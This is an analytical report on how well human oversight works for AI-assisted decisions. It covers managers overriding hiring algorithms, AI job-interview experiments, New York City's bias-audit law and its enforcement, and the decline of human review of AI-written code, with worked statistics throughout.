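*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined whether overriding an algorithm's recommendation leads to better hires, measured by how long the people hired stayed. It covered 15 firms that filled the same type of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and cognitive ability, and an algorithm converted each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers saw the rating alongside the usual interviews and CVs, and could still hire whoever they preferred.

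Hoffman and colleagues compared locations that had the test with locations that didn't yet have it, and estimated that people hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer. Longer stays are valuable to firms whose median worker spends the first weeks in paid training and leaves after 99 days.

The investigators then looked at managers who hired against the ratings, which rank green above yellow and yellow above red. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose that three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The yellow applicant was hired over two green ones, which makes 2 exceptions. If the manager had hired both yellow applicants, each would have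 been chosen over three green ones, making the maximum of 6 exceptions. The exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33 percent.

Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the average exception rate was 22 percent. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed at least as long.

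Weak applicants might explain this pattern, because a manager whose green applicants happen to be poor would sensibly make more exceptions and still end up with worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues tested this by following applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among those passed over for a red applicant, green applicants stayed 14 percent longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants stayed 12 percent longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4 percent longer, but that difference is too uncertain to mean much. Managers weren't giving up longer stays for faster work either, since exceptions showed no clear relation to output per hour among the 62,427 workers with output data.

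This study was not an experiment, and nobody recorded job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down and a yellow applicant takes it, the manager appears to have chosen to make an exception but didn't. The result held among groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely but still possible.

The findings give employers with similar jobs reason to doubt that the right to override is a safeguard in itself. Managers in these firms often overrode the test, and on average this seems to have reduced its benefit to their employers. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also lost accuracy by overriding correct recommendations. But some of the managers' overrides may have been good decisions, and no firm tested removing the right to override. Hoffman and colleagues suggest capping exceptions or giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. They also caution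 that managers' judgement may be more valuable in skilled or team-based work.

The study also did not examine fairness. Tenure is close to what the developer advertised the test as improving, so the test should do well on that measure. The data would not distinguish a manager who overrode the ratings because they disadvantaged a group of applicants from any other manager who made many exceptions. An employer needs to decide what overrides are for before it can judge whether managers use them well.

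### Experiments with AI interviews

More recent field experiments have randomly assigned thousands of real applicants to different kinds of interview. In all of them, AI conducted or scored interviews, but the investigators did not vary the humans' role in the decision.

The largest study, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), was conducted with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main results compare applications assigned directly to a human interviewer with those assigned directly to an AI interviewer, 53,660 in total (*From Matching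 Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that AI interviews raised job offers by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and 30-day retention by 17 percent. Jabarian and Henkel link these gains to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more relevant information. The experiment can't show how well recruiters would catch a misleading interview. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

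*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for a junior programming job at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the investigators work. The job drew 36,838 applications, and 34,493 applicants remained after the investigators dropped everyone who had applied more than once. They randomly assigned applicants either to go straight to a recruiter or to be invited first to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Three-quarters of those invited never completed the interview. In both groups, human recruiters chose 35 finalists, and a hiring manager interviewed them without knowing which group they came from.

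The manager passed 54 percent of finalists from the AI group and 34 percent of the others. Although there were many applicants, this comparison includes only 70 people. If the groups did not really differ, a gap of 20 points or more would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. However, the gap is statistically significant after adjusting for the finalists' characteristics.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing a guardrail. All 1,108 applicants had completed the AI interview, and every recruiter saw the CV and an automated score for it. Some recruiters, chosen at random, also saw the AI's report on the interview. Those who saw the report picked finalists with lower CV scores, and the hiring manager passed 46 percent of those finalists, compared with 29 percent of those chosen without the report. Better evidence of what applicants could do seems to have helped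 recruiters depart from the CV score for good reasons. However, the report is itself an AI output with its own grades, and the experiment didn't measure whether recruiters noticed errors in it. The report links to a video and transcript of the interview, but recruiters typically don't open them.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, Monash University, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,296 applicants for US technology jobs. Applicants were randomly assigned to just confirm their interest, attend a live online interview or record their interview answers. Of those assigned to each group, 85 percent confirmed their interest, 68 percent attended the live interview and 40 percent recorded answers. The investigators also varied whether the invitation to record answers named an AI or a person as the assessor, and this made no clear difference.

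Professional recruiters and a commercial AI then scored the same completed interviews separately. The recruiters didn't know that the AI scores existed, so they had nothing to override. The share of women would have been over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI's scores than on one based on the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. If those recruiters had adjusted the AI's shortlist towards their own judgement, they would probably have removed women from it, which is the reverse of what happened at Jobindex. Whether human review makes a shortlist more balanced depends on which applicants the particular AI and recruiters tend to score higher.

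Two studies by Zhou and colleagues, summarised in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, tested the effect of adding a human manager's review after an AI had rejected an applicant. The added review improved applicants' opinions of the organisation. This gives employers a reason to offer one, but applicants' opinions can improve whether or not the manager catches the AI's mistakes.

### How much control recruiters feel they have

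Field data show what recruiters decided, but not how they understood their role. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews, held between September and December 2025, with 22 US recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that the decisions were theirs. Many described the AI as doing low-level work such as filtering applications or taking notes.

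Their accounts of a normal working day were less reassuring. One recruiter said she trusted her AI filter and didn't need to double-check whom it had removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15 percent of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She said she still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent only followed her instructions. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

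The AI also influenced decisions before there were applicants to assess. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and the rubrics for scoring the answers. Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect" for this reason. A recruiter may assess each applicant carefully against a rubric without questioning whether its criteria are the right ones. Counting overrides would not detect this influence, because the recruiter has no recommendation to override.

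Several recruiters had little say in whether to use AI. One said their company had set a goal of using it to be more productive in the coming year, and each department had to look for ways to do so. A recruiter in that position probably couldn't spend much of the time saved on checking the AI's work. Some recruiters had also stopped trusting CVs that looked AI-written and relied instead on "gut instinct" or their sense of whether a person would fit the company's culture. This kind of human judgement may have led the managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues to hire people who soon left.

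Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of the participants, and people who agree to discuss their use of AI may differ from those who don't. Participants may also have wanted to sound responsible, though that would make their admissions of unchecked work more credible. Nobody checked the participants' decisions against correct answers, so the filters they trusted may have been accurate.

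The interviews show how a recruiter can have the final say over every hire but no influence over most rejections. At Jobindex, a recruiter who distrusted the AI's list could find other candidates through her own search. The recruiter who never double-checks her filter has given up that chance, and no human will review the applicants the filter removed unless someone deliberately opens their files.

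## Bias audits, notices and alternative routes for applicants

In November 2021 the New York City Council passed *Local Law 144*, which bars employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Many employers must also publish a yearly count of whom the tool selected and rejected, which would include applicants whose files no recruiter ever opens. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The audit is a form of monitoring, and the law also mentions a fallback by requiring employers to tell applicants how to ask for a different selection process.

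### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds.

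In practice, the employer decides whether any of these measures applies. If two companies buy the same CV-scoring system, the one that ranks applicants by score alone needs an audit, but the one that tells its recruiters to give the score less weight than work experience does not. Applicants to the second company see no audit report, although the same software scored their CVs. Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's decision about whether it applies.

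The test works only if employers know how much weight their recruiters give the score. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were free to ignore the AI, but their choices still reflected its moderate bias. A company could honestly call the score one factor among several and skip the audit, even though the score determines most of its decisions.

The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final choice, for jobs at an office in the city or remote jobs attached to one. It does not cover searches for people who haven't applied, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A system like the one at Jobindex, which recommends people from a CV database, would therefore need no audit.

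### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

The auditor must not have helped to develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. If the tool selects or classifies applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then the share of each group that scored above it. This share, the scoring rate, takes the place of the selection rate. In one of the department's examples, 54.3 percent of 92 men and 44.7 percent of 76 women scored above the median for "culture fit", so the impact ratio for women is

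0.447 / 0.543 ≈ 0.82.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, all the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. An employer that uses a tool without a current audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The employer does not have to change the tool or stop using it, even if the audit results are poor. The department confirms this in its answers to employers and adds that they must still comply with discrimination law.

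The rule requires only one ratio per group, so the published figures can't show whether a recruiter's review narrowed the gap or widened it.

### Notices and the request for another process

Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool, and must name the qualifications and characteristics it assesses. They can do this in the job advertisement, by post or email, or on the careers page of their website. A notice on the careers page need not refer to any particular job, so one permanent notice can cover every vacancy.

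The City Council's text requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but the department states that nothing in its rule requires employers to provide an alternative process. The rule requires them only to explain how to request one, or an accommodation under other laws, "if available". This gives applicants much less than the right to human assessment that the Council's wording suggests, or the right to "opt out" described in a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An applicant with a disability may have a claim to an accommodation under disability law, but an employer can refuse anyone else's request.

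An applicant who asks for a human assessor and gets one may not be better off. The law doesn't require audits of human recruiters, so applicants can't compare the two routes. Asking for a human might have lowered a woman's chances in the Monash University experiment but raised them at Jobindex. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring employers to report on the human alternative as well.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

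Wright and colleagues tested how much of this information an applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired graduates of Cornell University. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

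These numbers don't give a rate of violations. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, may have correctly concluded that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one, or may have posted its report somewhere the students didn't look. It may also be breaking the law by using a tool without knowing about the law, using one while still waiting for an auditor, or withholding the results. A missing notice is just as ambiguous, because the employer may email notices to applicants, and the students never applied for a job. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied reports that the students had missed.

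The employer-published reports that Wright and colleagues collected look favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53 percent of those audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

The two results are closer than they appear, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Suppose that an audit reports 20 ratios and that each has a 3 percent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is below 0.8 is

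1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46,

so nearly half of all audits would contain a low ratio even though 97 percent of ratios pass.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

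Withholding audit results can cost an employer less than publishing them. Wright and colleagues estimate that a year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit that relies on the published ratios could cost more. The threat from federal regulators has probably weakened since that study, because the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in 2025 (The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI*, 2026), but employers still face private lawsuits.

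### How well the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible instances.

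This comparison has the same weakness as testing a recruiter by having colleagues reassess her files. Nobody has confirmed the 17 potential problems, so the department's true detection rate is unknown. But the department had skipped steps that might have helped, including using its own enforcement workbook and advice from the city's technology office.

The department relied on complaints to find further violations, and few complaints could have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls went to the wrong place. Applicants also have trouble knowing what to complain about because they can't see how much weight an employer gives a score.

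The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write formal procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations would be the biggest improvement because a document on a website can't show how recruiters use the score.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), reports that the department has since gained money, staff and technical expertise and is stepping up enforcement generally under Commissioner Sam Levine. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, pricing models and customer-service chatbots. A larger budget could improve enforcement of the rules on hiring tools, but the department has many other priorities, including subscriptions and hidden fees. Repeating the Comptroller's check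 on a new set of companies would give better evidence of whether that enforcement has improved. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the original check as evidence of "significant enforcement gaps".

The City Council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a city agency to study how automated tools affect municipal employees, including how they are hired. The law does not cover private employers and sets no deadline for completing the study.

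### How uncertain an impact ratio is

Even a complete and honest audit can mislead if the numbers are small. Suppose that a tool selects 22 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men, which gives the familiar ratio of 0.73 and fails the four-fifths rule. To see how far chance could have moved it, a statistician would calculate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/22 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.217.

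The 95 percent interval then runs from 0.73 × e^(−1.96 × 0.217) ≈ 0.48 to 0.73 × e^(1.96 × 0.217) ≈ 1.12. It includes 1, so the data are compatible with equal selection rates for men and women. They are equally compatible with a tool that selects women at little more than half the men's rate.

A passing result can be just as uncertain. If the tool had selected 27 of the 100 women, the ratio would be 0.90 and the employer would pass. But the interval would run from 0.61 to 1.32, so the audit could not rule out a serious disparity.

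With a larger sample, in which 220 of 1,000 women and 600 of 2,000 men are selected, the interval narrows to between 0.64 and 0.84. That rules out parity but still leaves open whether the true ratio is above 0.8.

Dividing by the highest rate can also make an unbiased tool look biased when some groups are tiny. Suppose members of every group have an even chance of scoring above the median. In a group of four, all four will do so about one time in 16. That group's scoring rate is then 100 percent, so a group with a rate of 50 percent gets an impact ratio of 0.5. The department's "culture fit" example contains two groups of four among 168 applicants. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, but these groups make up 2.4 percent each.

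Leaving out small groups reduces such accidents but disadvantages the people in them. In the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios because the groups were small, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

The rule does not require a confidence interval or a significance test, though readers can calculate the interval if the employer has published the counts. An employer with too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit may use artificial test data, but the department has set no standard for statistical significance and leaves that judgement to the auditor.

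### Whose applicants the audit describes

An interval accounts only for chance, and the audits have other gaps that can be larger. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. They calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group. If x applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

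selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x).

In the example where the tool selected 22 of 100 women, suppose it also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 22/120, or 18 percent. If it selected every one, the rate would be 42/120, or 35 percent. With the men's rate still at 30 percent, the impact ratio could be from 0.61 to 1.17.

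Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure would be 28 percent. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme case is unlikely, and the 28 percent figure is a better guide to how often missing data could turn a pass into a failure.

Some audits describe other companies' applicants. An employer can rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. This matters because one employer may interview half of its applicants and another only the top few.

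The median used for scoring tools hides the same difference. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Test data can be even less informative. About 16 percent of the reports used it, and in at least one of them the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group, so the audit's results would be much the same however biased the real tool was.

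### Effects on employers and applicants

Neither Wright et al. nor Gerchick et al. measured whether audits made hiring fairer. Both studied published documents, and an employer can publish a correct report every year without changing how it hires. Wright et al. conclude that public information can't show whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

The best evidence of a change in behaviour is one company's reply to the survey. The company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This removes any bias the tools had, but applicants now depend on human recruiters, who may be more or less biased.

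Repeated audits could show whether tools improve. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, 13 of which had a 2024 counterpart. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others used newer data or a mixture. Many didn't identify the version of the tool. A rise in a ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could therefore mean that the vendor improved the tool or that the auditor used data from different applicants.

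Neither study counted how many applicants asked for another process. The students' experience suggests that many applicants never learn that they can ask. On unsuccessful searches, the students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice. A low number of requests would therefore be hard to interpret, because applicants who don't ask may be satisfied with the process or unaware of the alternative. Employers could supply more useful figures by recording how many people saw the notice, asked for an alternative and received one.

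The Monash experiment tested one element of a notice, whether it named an AI or a person as the assessor, and found no clear difference. Applicants saw no audit results and were offered no alternative, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to a full notice. Disclosure can also have unwanted effects. Wright and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment by Leibbrandt and List, which found that equal-opportunity statements can reduce applications from minority job seekers.

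### The case for keeping audits

The New York law has made more than 100 audits public, and without it outsiders would know even less about these tools. Wright and colleagues expect its main benefit to be inside companies, where preparing an audit makes employers measure their results, discuss what their tools do and consider whether they need them. This is plausible and consistent with the case of the company that withdrew its tools from New York, but one case is very little evidence.

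Critics can point out that audits create false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. An employer that believes such a claim may check its recruiters' decisions less carefully. The current law also puts honest employers at a disadvantage, because publishing poor results exposes them to lawsuits, a risk that other employers avoid by declaring themselves exempt.

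Most of these faults are specific to this law rather than inherent in auditing. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public archive, version numbers for tools, bounds for missing data and results at several score thresholds. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Employers can do most of this without new legislation. An employer can calculate the ratio for its own applicants at the threshold it uses, before and after the recruiter's review, and report the interval with it.

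## Human review of code written by AI

Software companies can see more of their code review than employers can see of their hiring. GitHub, where many teams keep their shared code, records who approved each pull request, when, and what they wrote. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to follow one company from before most of its developers used AI until AI wrote most of their code. The paper's November 2026 version covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

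The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers had unlimited use of two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written.

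The researchers mainly wanted to know how much AI raised output, but they also recorded how the review process changed. Those records are the most detailed evidence here on what happens to a guardrail when AI multiplies the work that passes through it.

### Comparing developers before and after they adopted AI

The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a "staggered" difference-in-differences design because the developers started using AI at different times. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters produced far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they started using AI.

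Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30 percent. Over the same period, colleagues whose AI use doesn't change go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10 percent. The estimated effect of AI is 1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18, or an 18 percent increase. If everyone at the company responded to the new target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, both figures would rise and the effect of the splitting would cancel out.

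In the researchers' preferred analysis, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, the initial rise and later growth together implied about 1.46 times the earlier output. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of a single average increase range from about 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method, and one of the stricter methods gives a result that isn't statistically significant. The design also assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Adopters' output was flat before adoption, which supports the assumption, but some may have changed their working habits the same month they took up the tools.

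This design can't show what caused the changes in review. Even developers who never used AI had to review colleagues' AI-written code, and no part of the company kept the old review process for comparison. He et al. therefore report the review figures as a description of one company over time. The changes could have come from the growing number of pull requests or from the company's decision to introduce AI reviewers. Output also grew most in newer repositories (each the store of code for one project), where teams may always have reviewed more lightly.

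The researchers deliberately included the effect of such process changes in their estimate of AI's effect on output. Some of the extra pull requests may therefore have passed because review became lighter, and a company that kept its old review standard might have gained less.

### How human review thinned out

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed as follows:

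| Kind of review | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval (no written comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the growth in code that no human reviewed, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 at the end. If the starting shares applied to the first 100, the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

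The number of pull requests with written human comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, but there were 50% more reviewers, so each person commented on about as many as before. In the company's records, the median reviewer likewise commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed feedback, and the extra pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

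AI-written code got at least as much scrutiny as other code written at the same time. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging. This comparison can't show whether standards fell for all code at once, which is what the company-wide figures suggest.

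The 90th-percentile waiting time for merged pull requests rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell. For pull requests that received a commented human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company recovered its speed by sending fewer pull requests through detailed human review. Late in the study, it also began to approve some automatically after an AI review, so safety depends partly on how good the automated reviewers are.

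### Silent approvals as a warning sign

A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it carefully. A short, correct change may need no comment, and a person may have less to add when an AI reviewer has already commented. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves without looking. The same ambiguity arises when a recruiter never overrides the AI.

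A company that monitors silent approvals has to choose the right measure. Silent approvals stayed at about 50 percent of all pull requests, so a manager who watched only that figure would have seen no change. But they rose from about 56 to 69 percent of the pull requests that a person reviewed, because the share with a written comment fell from 39 of every 89 to 21 of every 68. The number of silent approvals per reviewer doubled, which shows the change even more clearly.

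The size of changes is a useful second check. The median pull request at the company grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Larger changes normally attract more comments, so the fall in commented reviews is less likely to mean that reviewers had less to say. A company could list large changes, or changes to payment or login code, that were approved without comment, and check how soon after opening the file the reviewer approved them. An approval of 800 lines after 40 seconds, for example, deserves a second look.

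He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review. A target for the number of comments would be a poor choice, because reviewers could meet it by writing trivial ones. Seeding errors in a few pull requests would give a better measure, since a reviewer can't find them without reading the code.

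### Did less human review do any harm?

The available quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written code. In the seven days after merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78).

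The lost human review may not have been worth much. Reviewers may have stopped looking at the changes that least needed review, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. If human review had been stopping many serious faults every week, a sharp fall in coverage should have visibly increased reverts and urgent fixes.

However, these measures would miss many kinds of harm. The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall even as the number of reverts rises, if other pull requests increase faster. For example, if 2 out of 100 pull requests are reverts one month and 5 out of 310 are reverts a year later, the share has fallen from 2 to 1.6 percent, although the team is undoing more than twice as many changes. At the company, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

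Developers may also prefer to patch a faulty change rather than revert it, since an AI tool can write a correction in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other type. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell how many of these fixes were for old faults and how many were for new faults in AI-written code.

The check on follow-up fixes is also narrow, because it counts only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within one or two weeks. It misses faults that a colleague repairs or that surface later. The published p-value also implies a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, so the check could miss a modest increase in faults.

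The researchers had no data on service failures and could not measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The maintenance research they cite is mixed. An earlier study by He and other colleagues found that open-source projects became more complex in the long run after adopting Cursor. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found no penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI.

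Even a complete count of escaped defects would not show whether human review made a difference. The researchers compared AI-written code with other code, and later months with earlier ones, but they did not compare pull requests that a person reviewed with similar ones that nobody reviewed. The AI tools improved during the study, so better code could have hidden the effect of weaker review. The flat rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. The flat rates don't justify another company dropping human review of code where a fault would be expensive.

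### Review in public repositories

One company with unlimited AI budgets may be unusual. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, offer a wider view. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub. About 61 percent of these pull requests had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from other AI agents, and 16 percent showed some human participation.

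The 61 percent figure includes pull requests that a person approved without commenting. Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't distinguish silent approval from no review. Under that rule, the rate of human review at the company He and colleagues studied would have fallen from about 39 to 21 percent, rather than from 89 to 68 percent. Some open-source maintainers also read changes and merge them without leaving any trace of their review.

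A more informative comparison covers only projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and people. In these projects, a person took part in 30.1 percent of the 9,616 pull requests by agents and 30.8 percent of the 5,574 by people. But about 26 percent of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2 percent on those written by people. A developer who only tells the agent to try again counts as taking part, but may not have evaluated the code. The remaining comments aren't all evaluations either, since Duma and colleagues counted remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review.

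*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found much higher review rates in 2,135 public repositories of organisations that develop AI. The study covered only merged pull requests and counted any formal review by a person other than the author, with or without comments. In June 2026, people had reviewed 71 percent of the pull requests with traces of AI use and 79 percent of the others. Over the nine months from October 2025, the typical gap was about 8 percentage points.

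The gap disappears if each repository counts in proportion to its number of core contributors. The rates for June are then 78.1 percent with AI and 78.2 percent without. To see how this can happen, imagine two projects that each review AI-written code exactly as often as other code:

| Project | Core contributors | Other pull requests | AI-written pull requests | Share reviewed, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
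| A | 40 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| B | 10 | 200 | 200 | 60% |

Across all pull requests, people reviewed 70 percent of those written by AI (280 of 400) and 76 percent of the rest (760 of 1,000). The rates differ because half of the AI-written pull requests come from project B, which reviews a smaller share of its pull requests. If the projects are weighted by number of contributors, A gets four-fifths of the weight and B one-fifth, and both rates are 76 percent.

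The pooled figure is right for estimating how much AI-written code gets merged without human review. The weighted figure is closer to what happens in the projects where most core contributors work, and it gives no sign that they review AI-written code less often. This agrees with the within-project comparisons by Duma and colleagues and the within-author comparisons by He and colleagues. Low review rates seem to be associated more with merging a lot of AI-written code for the size of the team than with reviewers' attitudes to AI. None of these comparisons is an experiment, though, and many of the pull requests without traces of AI probably contain some AI-written code, since developers can use several AI tools without leaving a trace.

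Bodkin and colleagues found the lowest review rates among 42 accounts they call fleet operators, each of which had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. Part of the drop comes from new projects joining the data, since the rate in projects that were active throughout was 44 percent that month. The researchers identified these accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI.

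Bodkin and colleagues also report that between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 percent of the original rate for code without traces of AI and 36 percent for code with them. They take this as a sign of reduced attention, but much of the fall comes from longer pull requests. Their monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of human comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewed pull requests with traces of AI averaged about 770 lines and also received 1.1 comments. If the additional lines are mostly routine, review has weakened less than the fall in comments per line suggests.

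### Much more code, slightly more software

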